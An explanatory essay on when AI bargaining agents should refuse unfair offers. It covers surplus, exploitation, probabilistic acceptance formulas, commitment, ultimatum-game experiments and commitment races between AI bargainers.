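# When AI Agents Should Refuse Deals to Avoid Being Exploited

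## What is surplus, and when is a bargaining agent being exploited?

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal settle its terms. An AI bargaining agent is software that bargains on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, against a counterpart that may be a human or another program. Companies already buy things this way. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently purchased items, with no human approving the result.

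Any such agent needs a rule for which offers to accept. Accepting any offer that beats having no deal seems reasonable for a single bargain, but it becomes a problem when counterparts can learn the rule.

Suppose a purchasing agent handles thousands of suppliers. Each purchase produces a total gain of 10 for the two sides, and suppliers have so far offered the agent 5 of it. Then one supplier offers 4. Accepting leaves the principal 4 better off than walking away would. But suppliers who learn that the agent takes 4 will stop offering 5, and the principal then gets 1 less on each of thousands of purchases. The agent can refuse the 4 instead, but then the principal gives up 4, the supplier gives up 6, and the whole gain of 10 is lost.

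### Surplus and the alternatives to a deal

Economists call the joint gain from a deal its surplus. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains it with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. These limits are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. The £20,000 between them is the surplus, and the sale price only decides how they split it. At £60,000 they gain £10,000 each. At £51,000 Aruna gains £1,000 and Mohan gains £19,000, but Aruna is still better off than if she had kept the house.

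The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if the talks fail, including its next best option, and it is rarely nothing. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up while Aruna and Mohan are haggling, in which case she would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000 and he would buy a different house at a profit of £7,000. Aruna should then not go below £53,000 or Mohan above £63,000, so the surplus they are dividing is £10,000. The 10 in the supplier example is likewise what remains after subtracting what buyer and supplier could each get elsewhere.

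An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Selling the house at any price in the range is efficient, even at a very lopsided price, while failing to sell it is not. Efficiency is therefore a reason to make a deal, but it doesn't help in choosing which one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria (outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own behaviour) over which the principals have conflicting preferences.

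Fairness doesn't fill the gap, because reasonable people disagree about what is fair. In one of the games that Stastny and colleagues use, two players can coordinate on payoffs of 4 and 1 or on payoffs of 2 and 2. Someone who cares about the total picks the first pair, and someone who cares about the worse-off player picks the second. A third respectable standard is to maximise the product of the expected payoffs, which a coin toss between the two pairs does. An agent's fair point is therefore only the division that this agent treats as fair, and its counterpart may have a different one.

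The simplest model of this is the ultimatum game. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money to divide, and the proposer makes a single offer to the other player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get the proposed amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, so the textbook prediction is that the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the responder takes it. But *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) summarises experiments in which proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent and responders often reject offers of around 20 percent.

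### Three meanings of "exploited"

In ordinary speech, an agent has been exploited when it got a bad deal that benefited the other side. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defines this more precisely in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each round, mutual cooperation gives both players 3 points and mutual defection gives both 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives totals of (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Suppose one program proposes to cooperate three times and defect once while the other cooperates every time, which would give the proposer 14 and the other program 9. If the other program accepts any improvement on the 8 points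 it would get without a deal, it will agree. Yudkowsky calls an agent exploitable relative to a fair bargain, here (12, 12), if it accepts outcomes where it gets less than its fair share and its opponent gets more.

Game theorists use the word for something else. *Exploitability* in their sense is a number, and it measures how much players could gain by switching to a best response, the policy that earns the most against what the others are doing. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) has a current version of the formula:

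$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N}\left[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here π is the full set of policies in play, N is the set of players and u is a player's expected payoff. The formula finds the most each player could gain by changing only its own policy, then averages this over the players. This average is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

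This is a very good measure for two-player zero-sum games such as two-handed poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, explains that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, and that a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average against anybody. The paper covers only zero-sum games because this guarantee is "less meaningful" in other games.

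For bargaining it is worse than less meaningful. Put the formula to work on an ultimatum game over 10, with whole-number offers from 1 to 9:

| Responder's rule | Proposer's offer | Responder gets | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Accept anything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse below 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Refuse below 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In the top row, the proposer could gain 4 by keeping 9 instead of 5, and the responder has nothing to gain by switching, so exploitability, the average of the two gains, is 2. Then the proposer learns what the responder will accept and offers 1. Neither can now gain by switching, so exploitability falls to zero just when the proposer is taking the most it can. Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a responder who gets 1 from one who gets 9.

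Looking at the worst case doesn't make the idea work, because the worst opponent in bargaining is one who refuses every deal, and all policies earn the same disagreement payoff against that opponent. In poker, by contrast, the worst opponent is one who plays well.

Researchers who study games that aren't zero-sum know this and use a different measure. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020), which studies play against opponents who make mistakes, reports exploitability only for its zero-sum games. For the others, it reports the policy's own payoff against an opponent who best-responds and breaks ties in the policy's favour. This is closer to what a principal cares about. With a surplus of 10, "accept anything" scores 1, "refuse below 5" scores 5 and "refuse below 9" scores 9. The measure therefore rates "refuse below 9" highest of the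 three, even though two agents that both follow that policy will never trade with each other.

The purchasing agent has to worry about the incentive it creates. If suppliers gain by pushing harder, they will push, and those who were content to offer 5 will learn that they could have got more. In the sense that matters to a principal, a policy is exploitable when a counterpart gains by pushing for an outcome worse for the agent than its fair point.

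Being exploited differs from getting an unfair deal, because exploitation depends on the agent's policy, not on any single outcome. In the four-round game, suppose the other program honestly believes that (11, 13) is the fair result. If the agent gives in, the other program earns 13 instead of 12, which gives everyone a reason to adopt beliefs about fairness that favor themselves. Yudkowsky suggests settling for something like (10, 11). The agent then earns less than its fair share, and less than if it had given in, but the other program also earns 11 instead of 12, so nobody would adopt a skewed idea of fairness to get that. The agent may accept unfair bargains as long as each reduction in its own payoff also reduces the other side's.

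Flexibility alone gives no such protection. Stastny and colleagues trained agents that could switch between two standards of fairness, which made them better at reaching agreement. But when a flexible agent met an agent that would accept only one of the standards, the flexible agent ended up following that standard.

Accepting a raw deal does not always create a bad incentive. A fixed counterpart is one whose offers do not depend on the agent's policy. For example, a supplier's head office may allow it to offer no more than 4. Refusing that offer wastes 10 and does not lead to a better one. A responsive counterpart adjusts its offers to what it knows about the agent, and refusal can improve the terms only when the counterpart is responsive. But responsive suppliers have every reason to pose as fixed ones, and they can easily claim that head office won't let them offer more.

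### Ways to burn surplus

Burned surplus is the gains that both sides lose when someone refuses, delays or cuts down a worthwhile deal. Refusing outright burns all of the surplus. In the supplier example, the principal gives up 4 to deter the supplier, which loses 6.

Delay gradually destroys the surplus. In Muthoo's example, a wage agreement comes only after production has been lost to a long strike. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) classify strikes, lawsuits and wars as "bargaining failures". Delay seldom hurts both sides equally. A firm with a full warehouse loses less from a strike than one with empty shelves, so Muthoo counts patience as a source of bargaining power. A principal who needs the goods by Friday should not expect an agent to gain much by stalling.

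The agent can also shrink the deal, as in Yudkowsky's example of (10, 11). He imagines each side preparing a descending list of such outcomes, say (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), with the agent's own share first, and falling back to no agreement only as a last resort. A purchasing agent might respond to a poor price by ordering half the quantity, but this works only if the supplier ends up with less. Yudkowsky gives a warning in which the buyer is the one being punished, and gets a lower price on half the usual quantity of paperclips. The punishment fails if the buyer can go next door, get the same terms again and end up with the full quantity for less money.

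Finally, an agent can accept the bad offer today and retaliate later. Stastny and colleagues' definition of a norm includes "punishment" policies that an agent switches to when it detects a violation. Retaliation destroys surplus in later deals, so the threat doesn't work against a supplier who never comes back. The agent may also misjudge what counts as a violation. In one of Stastny and colleagues' test games, agents classified some of the other player's moves as defection and punished them, when the other player was only following a different impartial standard of fairness.

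### Choosing before the offer and choosing after it

Once the offer of 4 has arrived, the agent gets 4 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. The same is true of every later offer of 4, so an agent that decides case by case will accept every time, and each decision will look right on its own. But accepting every time can still be a bad rule, because the offers an agent receives depend on the rule it follows.

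In a simplified version, suppliers can offer only 4 or 5, and responsive suppliers know the agent's rule. If the agent accepts 4, everyone offers 4 and the principal averages 4. If it always refuses 4, responsive suppliers offer 5, fixed suppliers still offer 4 and get no deal, and the principal averages 5 times the responsive share. Always refusing 4 is better for the principal only when more than 80 percent of suppliers are responsive, so choosing a rule in advance does not always favour refusing low offers. A refusal schedule, which gives a probability of refusing each possible offer, is less crude than flat refusal because it can discourage low offers while still accepting many of them.

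The rule is hard to stick to once a low offer arrives. The usual solution is commitment, which Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would still gain from paying $19,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave the buyer $4,000 worse off than walking away, so refusing is the better choice even after the offer arrives. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

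Schelling saw that a bargaining agent can do the same job. If a board authorises its buyer to spend at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the buyer cannot offer more. But the seller must know about the instructions in time, since a secret commitment only reduces the buyer's flexibility without influencing the seller. Both sides can also commit themselves. If they bargain by letter and each sends a binding demand before reading the other's, the demands may be incompatible, and then there is no sale.

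Some evidence suggests that people choose differently when they choose in advance. De Melo and colleagues had 145 online participants respond to offers of 2 or 3 lottery tickets out of 20. Some answered directly, while others first specified which offers a computer agent, or another person, should accept for them. The direct group accepted 53 percent of these offers, compared with 37 percent for those programming an agent and 38 percent for those instructing a person. These figures combine the ultimatum game with the "impunity game", in which the proposer keeps their share even after a refusal, so refusing punishes nobody. The effect of delegating did not differ significantly between the two games, so it would be a mistake to attribute the lower acceptance rates to deterrence. The researchers' explanation, that working through all the possible offers makes people think about social norms,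 seems more plausible.

### One policy, thousands of counterparts

Software can apply one policy everywhere at once, whereas human buyers make exceptions, have bad days, and differ from one another. Pactum, which supplies Walmart's negotiating software, claimed to negotiate contracts with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously, with average savings of 3 percent, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. The software's authority varies. A year earlier, Revilla and Saenz had classed the Maersk and Vodafone systems as semi-autonomous, and at Maersk a human expert approved the final agreement.

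Because the agent uses one policy in so many encounters, a weakness that one supplier finds is open to all the others. The agent can also recover what it loses by refusing one deal, because its reputation can get it better terms from other suppliers. Suppliers can test the policy by making their offers slightly worse on small orders, noting where the refusals begin, and using what they learn on a large order. A policy that refuses at random takes more tries to learn, but a supplier with enough orders can learn it. The counterpart in Yudkowsky's example reads the agent's code, so it needs no tries.

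Being easy to read can help the agent, since a commitment works only when the other side can see it. But Schelling's board could not meet for months to change its position, while a company can rewrite its agent's policy overnight. A supplier who has read the current policy knows what the agent will refuse today, but may reasonably wonder whether it will still refuse next week if the company is running out of stock.

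## How often must an agent refuse an unfair offer to make it unprofitable?

A supplier who offers the agent 4 out of 10, when the agent regards 5 as fair, is trying to keep 6. To make this unprofitable, the agent only has to refuse often enough that the supplier averages less than the 5 it would have kept by offering an even split. If the agent accepts with probability p, the supplier averages 6p, which is below 5 whenever p is below 5/6. The agent therefore needs to refuse slightly more than one in six of these offers.

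### The acceptance formula

In general, let F be the counterpart's payoff at the agent's fair point, x its payoff under the deal it proposes, and d its disagreement payoff. The counterpart gets x when the agent accepts and d when the agent refuses, so pushing doesn't pay as long as

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,d < F$$

Solving for p gives the limit on how often the agent can accept:

$$p < \frac{F-d}{x-d}$$

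The agent always accepts offers at or above its fair point and uses the formula for anything worse. The formula doesn't include the agent's own payoff because its purpose is to change what the counterpart earns.

An offer of 1 leaves the supplier with 9, so the agent can accept it just under 5/9 of the time. Even though the agent accepts this terrible offer more often than not, the supplier averages slightly less than 5 and would have earned more from a fair offer. The table compares the formula with a simpler rule, accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer.

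| Offer to the agent | Formula: accept just under | Agent averages | Simpler rule: accept | Agent averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 | 10% | 0.10 |

An agent that refused every offer below 5 would earn nothing in any of these rows. The simpler rule makes 5 the counterpart's best offer, but it wastes far more value than necessary. Taken literally, it also refuses half of all fair offers, so two sides who agree on what is fair would average 2.5 each.

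Refusing more often in order to get more than half doesn't work well either. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post explaining the rule, suggested that the agent accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. The counterpart's best reply is to offer two thirds, which the agent accepts only four times in nine, so out of 10 the agent averages about 3 and the counterpart about 1.5.

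Another commenter correctly objected that random refusal can't draw a higher offer than a firm threshold would. A supplier who knows the policy and cares only about profit will offer 5 in both cases. The formula helps with everyone else, such as suppliers who honestly think 4 is fair or whose head office won't let them offer more. An agent with a firm threshold gets nothing from these suppliers, while an agent using the formula gets 3.33 on average.

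The same commenter worried that overoptimistic counterparts would gamble on a low offer when they would have given in to a firm threshold. Compared with that threshold, the formula earns the agent 1.67 less from each supplier who gambles this way and 3.33 more from each supplier who was never going to offer more than 4. So the formula does better unless the gamblers outnumber the others by more than two to one.

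The formula also makes refusal worthwhile in more markets. In the earlier example where suppliers offer either 4 or 5, flat refusal was worthwhile only when more than 80 percent of them were responsive. With the formula, the threshold is 40 percent.

An agent that leaves out the counterpart's disagreement payoff can accept unfair offers too often. In Muthoo's house sale, Mohan could gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. Suppose Aruna's agent regards £58,000, the middle of the range that suits both sides, as fair. Mohan would gain £12,000 at that price and £15,000 if he bought the house for £55,000. To make the lower offer unprofitable, the agent must accept it less than (12 − 7)/(15 − 7), or 62.5 percent, of the time. If the agent ignored the other house, it would calculate 12/15 and accept 80 percent of the time. Mohan would then average £13,400 by offering £55,000, which is more than he would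 gain from a fair offer.

### Giving in to threats 97 percent of the time

The formula also covers threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, both lose 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2, so we can treat that as the fair point.

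If the other driver commits to going straight ahead, that driver's F is 2, x is 5 and d is −100, so the agent can swerve just under 102/105 (about 97 percent) of the time. The agent's average payoff is then roughly −3.8. It would lose only 1 by swerving every time, but that would make the commitment profitable for every other driver. If it never swerved, it would lose 100 each time a driver made the commitment.

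Rare refusals are enough here because each one is disastrous for the other driver. In general, the more a refusal hurts the counterpart, the less often the agent has to refuse. But this means the agent can choose the wrong refusal rate if it misjudges the damage. If the other driver loses 50 in a crash instead of 100, an agent that swerves 97 percent of the time leaves that driver with an average of 3.35, which makes the threat profitable. A principal may also not want an agent that deliberately crashes one time in 35, even if that deters threats.

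### How the rule developed

Yudkowsky's original version, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), relied on shrinking the deal, without randomness. He noted that his definition ruled out giving in to blackmail. An agent that randomises can give in most of the time and still leave the other side with less than its fair payoff on average, as the driver in the game of chicken does.

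A commenter introduced the randomness. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, the other program insists on (11, 13), and both get 8 without a deal. The commenter proposed that the agent accept with 80 percent probability, so the other program averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 and the agent averages 10.4. Both do better than at (10, 11), the compromise Yudkowsky had suggested.

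A reply called this exploitable because the other program still gets its full fair payoff while the agent does worse. The agent can fix this by accepting slightly less than 80 percent of the time, which is why the rule says "just under."

Even a small margin matters, because at exactly 80 percent the other program is indifferent and might make the unfair offer anyway. One commenter imagined agents called "pirates" that maximise their own payoff and, when two options tie, choose the one that's worse for the other side. Even a tiny penalty for unfair offers would deter pirates, since they put their own payoff first.

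The margin should also grow as offers get worse. If every low offer earns the supplier the same average of 4.99, a supplier who has already decided to offer 4 loses nothing by offering 1. An agent could instead accept offers of 4, 3, 2 and 1 about 82, 69, 59 and 51 percent of the time, so that the supplier earns an average of 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 respectively. It would need a wider margin if suppliers often met agents that accept anything.

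Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, proposed a variant that wastes less. Each side states what outcome it thinks is fair for both, then receives what the other side thinks it should get. In the four-round game this gives (11, 12), which is better for the agent than the 10.4 it gets by randomising and no worse for the other program. If the surplus is 10, the supplier thinks the agent should get 4, and the agent thinks the supplier should get 5, then each gets that amount and 1 is wasted.

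But somebody has to destroy that 1 without reducing the agent's share, which an ordinary refusal can't do. The commenter who proposed the 80 percent rule suggested letting a third party collect the leftover, but saw that the third party might then bribe one of the others. Armstrong's variant also creates a bad incentive. My opinion about fairness affects only your payoff, so I can threaten to adopt a harsher one without lowering my own, and a pirate would adopt one without threatening first.

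Scott Garrabrant turned the idea into a theorem in the 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles*. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though it may be exploiting others. The theorem assumes that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that leaves it unexploited, and that its acceptable responses don't change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Garrabrant uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that the fair sets then always overlap, and has the players choose a Pareto-efficient outcome from the overlap.

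In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome acceptable to both gives them about 0.77 each, which is less than the 0.8 each thought the other deserved.

In another example, one player always cooperates and regards that as fair. Every outcome in the overlap is then efficient, including those where the other player exploits the cooperator, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. Garrabrant's procedure therefore doesn't protect players from exploitation that their own fair sets allow.

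Yudkowsky later adopted random refusal in a novel that *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes. He explains there that a low offer "could be an honest mistake", so the agent should make it unprofitable without trying to destroy everything the other side hoped to gain. If the agent refuses a supplier's offer of 4, the supplier has no reason to see the refusal as revenge.

### Counterparts who try again

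All of this assumes that a refusal ends the matter, and in ordinary business it usually doesn't.

Suppose the agent applies the formula to each offer separately. A supplier can offer 1 and, if the agent refuses, offer 5. The first offer earns the supplier 9 with probability 5/9, and the second earns it 5 the other 4/9 of the time:

$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 9 + \tfrac{4}{9}\times 5 \approx 7.2$$

The agent gets the remaining 2.8. They always reach a deal, so they lose no surplus, and the agent's refusal only makes the supplier send a second email. A more patient supplier could raise its offer one step at a time from 1 to 5 and average 8.3. If retries are free and unlimited, it can repeat the offer of 1 until the agent accepts, and get 9.

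The formula is still right, but the agent has used the wrong value for d, the counterpart's disagreement payoff. It should be what the counterpart can expect after a refusal, including from its next attempt. If the supplier can always come back and get 5, then d equals F, the numerator is zero, and the agent has to refuse every offer below 5. If the supplier loses enough by coming back that it expects only 4, the agent can accept an offer of 4 just under half the time and an offer of 1 just under a fifth of the time.

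The agent can also make retrying less attractive by being tougher on later offers. It needs to keep the supplier's average payoff from the whole sequence below 5. If the agent accepts an opening offer of 1 with probability 1/3, it can accept a follow-up offer of 5 less than 60 percent of the time. If it accepts the opening offer 5/9 of the time, the supplier already averages 5 from that offer alone, so the agent has to refuse any later offer, even a fair one.

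Refusing to reopen talks after rejecting an offer is an unpleasant policy to commit to, because counterparts can have good reasons for improving an offer. After the refusal, a supplier may have tried another buyer and found that its alternatives were worse than it thought, or learned that its materials will cost less than expected. The agent loses these deals if it never reopens talks, but reopening them freely encourages suppliers to invent such stories.

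A compromise is for the agent to refuse all low opening offers, explain the policy, haggle as usual, and randomise only whether to accept the supplier's last offer. It is hard to know which offer is the last, because suppliers often call an offer final when it isn't. The agent can hold them to it only by refusing to hear another. Even then, a supplier might come back the next week with a slightly different order or through a reseller, and the agent would have to recognise that they were bargaining over the same surplus.

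### What the agent has to know

All three numbers in the formula describe the counterpart. An agent buying something worth 100 to its principal may believe that the supplier's costs are 90. It would then treat 95 as a fair price and accept 96 just under 5/6 of the time. If the supplier's costs are really 86, the surplus is 14 and an even split puts the price at 93. The supplier can charge 95, which the agent always accepts, and make 9 instead of 7. The agent never receives an offer it regards as unfair, yet it pays 2 more than the even-split price on every purchase.

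To be safe against both possibilities, the agent would have to accept 95 at most 78 percent of the time, and it would sometimes refuse fair offers from suppliers whose costs really are 90. The less the agent knows about what the counterpart stands to gain, the lower the safe acceptance rate. If it can't set an upper limit on that gain, the only acceptance rate certain to deter unfair offers is zero.

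The agent must also be able to see what it is being offered. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who observes the other side's claim only imperfectly, much as a buyer may know a shipment's price before knowing its quality. Some bargaining then ends in conflict even though each side knows the other's preferences, and noisier observation makes conflict more likely. Repeated dealing can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if the responder's information is private. For example, a supplier doesn't learn much from a refusal if it can't tell which of its shipments the agent considered substandard.

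The agent also needs to decide which deal is fair. The formula works in any units for the counterpart's payoffs, because changing the units or the zero point leaves the ratio the same, but dividing the gains evenly requires some way to compare what they are worth to each party. Readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed this out, and he agreed, saying that he was assuming a "magical" solution to the fairness problem in order to ask what an agent should do once it had one. One commenter recommended maximising the product of the two sides' gains over no deal, which doesn't depend on the units either, but a counterpart may use another standard.

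Revising the fair point after a run of refusals is risky. If the agent moves it towards whatever its counterparts demand, they can shift it further by demanding more. The acceptance rates don't prevent this, because the agent calculates them from the new fair point. One participant in the discussion thought that any agent which adjusts to others in this way is trivially exploitable. Another replied that only some kinds of adjustment make an agent exploitable, which seems right, because an agent can learn that a supplier's work is harder than it had assumed without treating the supplier's demand as evidence of it.

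Finally, the counterpart has to believe in the probabilities. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who runs a risk-analytics team at a financial technology company, tried the idea on a boss before a year-end review. The author promised to stay definitely after the top rating, with 90 percent probability after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent after a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed.

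The story is appealing, but it is a weak test of the policy. The author hadn't worked out how much the company would save by giving a lower rating, so the percentages may have been too high or too low to deter it. The boss also didn't see the die. The author had offered to use a random number that the company could check, but the company didn't think it was necessary. Suppliers would have more reason to be suspicious, and a supplier with only one order couldn't check the policy by counting refusals.

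### Do people refuse often enough?

People were refusing low offers long before anyone calculated how often they should. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that Werner Güth and two students ran the first ultimatum-game experiment. The results appeared in 1982. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the proposers offered 37 percent on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32 percent, only two offered an even split, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

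Later experiments found much the same thing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered an average of 40 percent of the money, and responders refused 16 percent of the offers.

Whether this deters anyone depends on which offers people refuse. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives refusal rates at each level for Kenyan farmers and American students, and *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* gives acceptance rates for three unequal splits in another sample. The table compares these rates with the formula, taking an even split as fair. The figures in brackets are what a proposer would earn on average out of 10. All the farmers and students accepted an even split, which therefore earns the proposer 5, so a low offer is more profitable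 if its figure is above 5.

| Offer out of 10 | Formula's limit | Kenyan farmers accept | US students accept | Third sample accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 96% (5.76) | 90% (5.40) | no figure |
| 3 | 71% | 52% (3.64) | 85% (5.95) | 45% (3.15) |
| 2 | 62.5% | 10% (0.80) | 65% (5.20) | 17% (1.36) |
| 1 | 56% | 0% (0.00) | 60% (5.40) | 11% (0.99) |

The students could be exploited with any offer below half. Even offering them 1 out of 10 would have earned a proposer more than offering half. The farmers were slightly too lenient when offered 4 and far harsher than necessary when offered less. They refused 90 percent of offers of 2, though refusing just over 37.5 percent would have made such offers unprofitable. The third sample was just as harsh.

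The farmers' pattern is probably closer to normal than the students'. Güth and Kocher conclude that the most profitable offer is usually either an even split or about 40 percent, and that acceptance rates quickly approach zero for offers below 20 percent. People generally make very low offers unprofitable, but they destroy much more surplus than they would by following the formula, and they let proposers get away with offering slightly less than half.

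Proposers seem to know which offers responders will accept. The most common offer was 40 percent among the farmers and 30 percent among the students, in each case the most profitable offer. In rural Missouri, where responders refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did, almost every proposer offered half. This fits the idea that refusals lead to better offers. But as CORE Econ points out, proposers and responders in each place came from the same population, so proposers may have made these offers because they shared the responders' views about fairness.

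Refusing an unfair offer punishes the proposer much less when someone else can still accept it. In a related experiment, a proposer made the same offer to two responders and needed only one of them to accept. Each responder refused less often, and the average accepted offer dropped from 43 percent of the amount being split to 26 percent.

People probably aren't following some version of the formula. In Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift would have put them in the giver's debt. Deterrence gives no reason to refuse such offers. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* found that people who do better on a test of reflective thinking accept more unfair offers, and the 2026 review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* links higher cognitive ability with accepting low offers.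 Accepting is sensible in a single anonymous game, because refusing can't improve any later offer.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that human responders also refuse less often when there is more money to divide, while the share proposers offer falls only slightly, by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data. The formula gives the same acceptance rate for a surplus of 10 as for a surplus of 10 million, because F and x grow in proportion to the surplus. A human buyer who is firm on small orders but gives way on big ones can be exploited on the orders where it costs the most.

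Software could refuse unfair offers at the same rate however much it loses by refusing, and even people seem to be firmer when they decide in advance. In the meta-analysis, responders who had to state their minimum before seeing the offer were less willing to accept, and proposers facing them offered more. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) also offers some theoretical support for making the receiver the firm side. It models populations in which humans and AI agents play the ultimatum game and successful strategies spread. Adding fair AI receivers almost eliminated mutually unfair play, while adding fair AI proposers had a smaller effect.

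## What happens when both sides refuse to be exploited?

Suppliers also have their own idea of a fair split. Suppose the agent and a supplier are dividing 10, and each thinks it deserves 6. The supplier offers 4 and tries to keep 6. The agent thinks the supplier deserves only 4, so under the acceptance formula it accepts just under 4/6 of the time. It refuses just over a third of these offers, and both sides get nothing each time it refuses.

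In general, if the side making the offer claims *a* and the side receiving it claims *b*, the receiver has to refuse slightly more than this share of offers:

$$\frac{a+b-10}{a}$$

The numerator is the overlap between the two claims. The table shows what happens when both sides claim the same amount.

| Each side claims | Offer | Refused | Side making the offer averages | Side receiving it averages | Burned surplus |
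|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 4.50 | 3.68 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 4 | 33% | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 3 | 57% | 3.00 | 1.29 | 5.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 75% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 89% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 8.89 |

Even a small bias wastes a large share of the surplus. Two sides dividing a surplus of 10 lose 18 percent of it if each claims 5.5, and if both claim 9, they get an average of only 1.11 between them.

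The losses would disappear if one side gave way. A supplier that cared only about money would offer 6 instead of 4, because it would then keep 4 every time, slightly more than it averages by insisting. But then the agent gets 6 because it claimed 6, and it would have got 9 by claiming 9. The formula protects whatever fair point the agent starts with, even an unreasonable one.

### Who adapts to whom?

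The formula deters only responsive counterparts, which adjust their offers to the agent's refusal schedule. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, asks in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* why anyone should expect a counterpart to adjust. The agent doesn't adapt its schedule to the supplier's demands, because that would let the supplier exploit it. The supplier can reason the same way, fixing its demand without looking at the schedule and expecting the agent to adapt.

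Schelling's bargainers, who post binding demands before reading each other's letters, have the same problem. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a theory of disagreement on Schelling's idea. In his model, both sides try to commit before they know how hard it will be to back down, and some talks fail even though both sides behave rationally.

People who study AI conflict call this a commitment race. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before discovering that the demands clash.

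A supplier that must fix its offer before it knows what kind of buyer it will meet can sensibly gamble on a low one. Suppose some buyers are pushovers who accept anything, and the rest think 5 is fair. Offering 5 earns the supplier 5 from everybody, while offering 4 earns it 6 from the pushovers. If the other buyers always refuse 4, the lower offer is better only when pushovers outnumber them by more than five to one. But if the other buyers refuse at random, just often enough that the supplier averages 4.9 from them, the lower offer is better as soon as there is more than one pushover for every ten of them. Random refusal loses fewer deals than always refusing low offers, but it does much less to deter suppliers who can't tell buyers apart.

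The supplier might not want to look at the other side's commitment before making its own, even though that is the obvious way to avoid conflict. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why with an example in which two AI bargainers, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. Bob can check a server to see Alice's program before he chooses his own, which lets him avoid making an incompatible demand. But Alice knows that anyone who looks is probably planning to adapt, so she has a reason to add a clause demanding more if Bob has looked. Bob must then choose between looking, which prevents conflict but gets him worse terms, and committing without looking, which risks conflict but may get him better ones.

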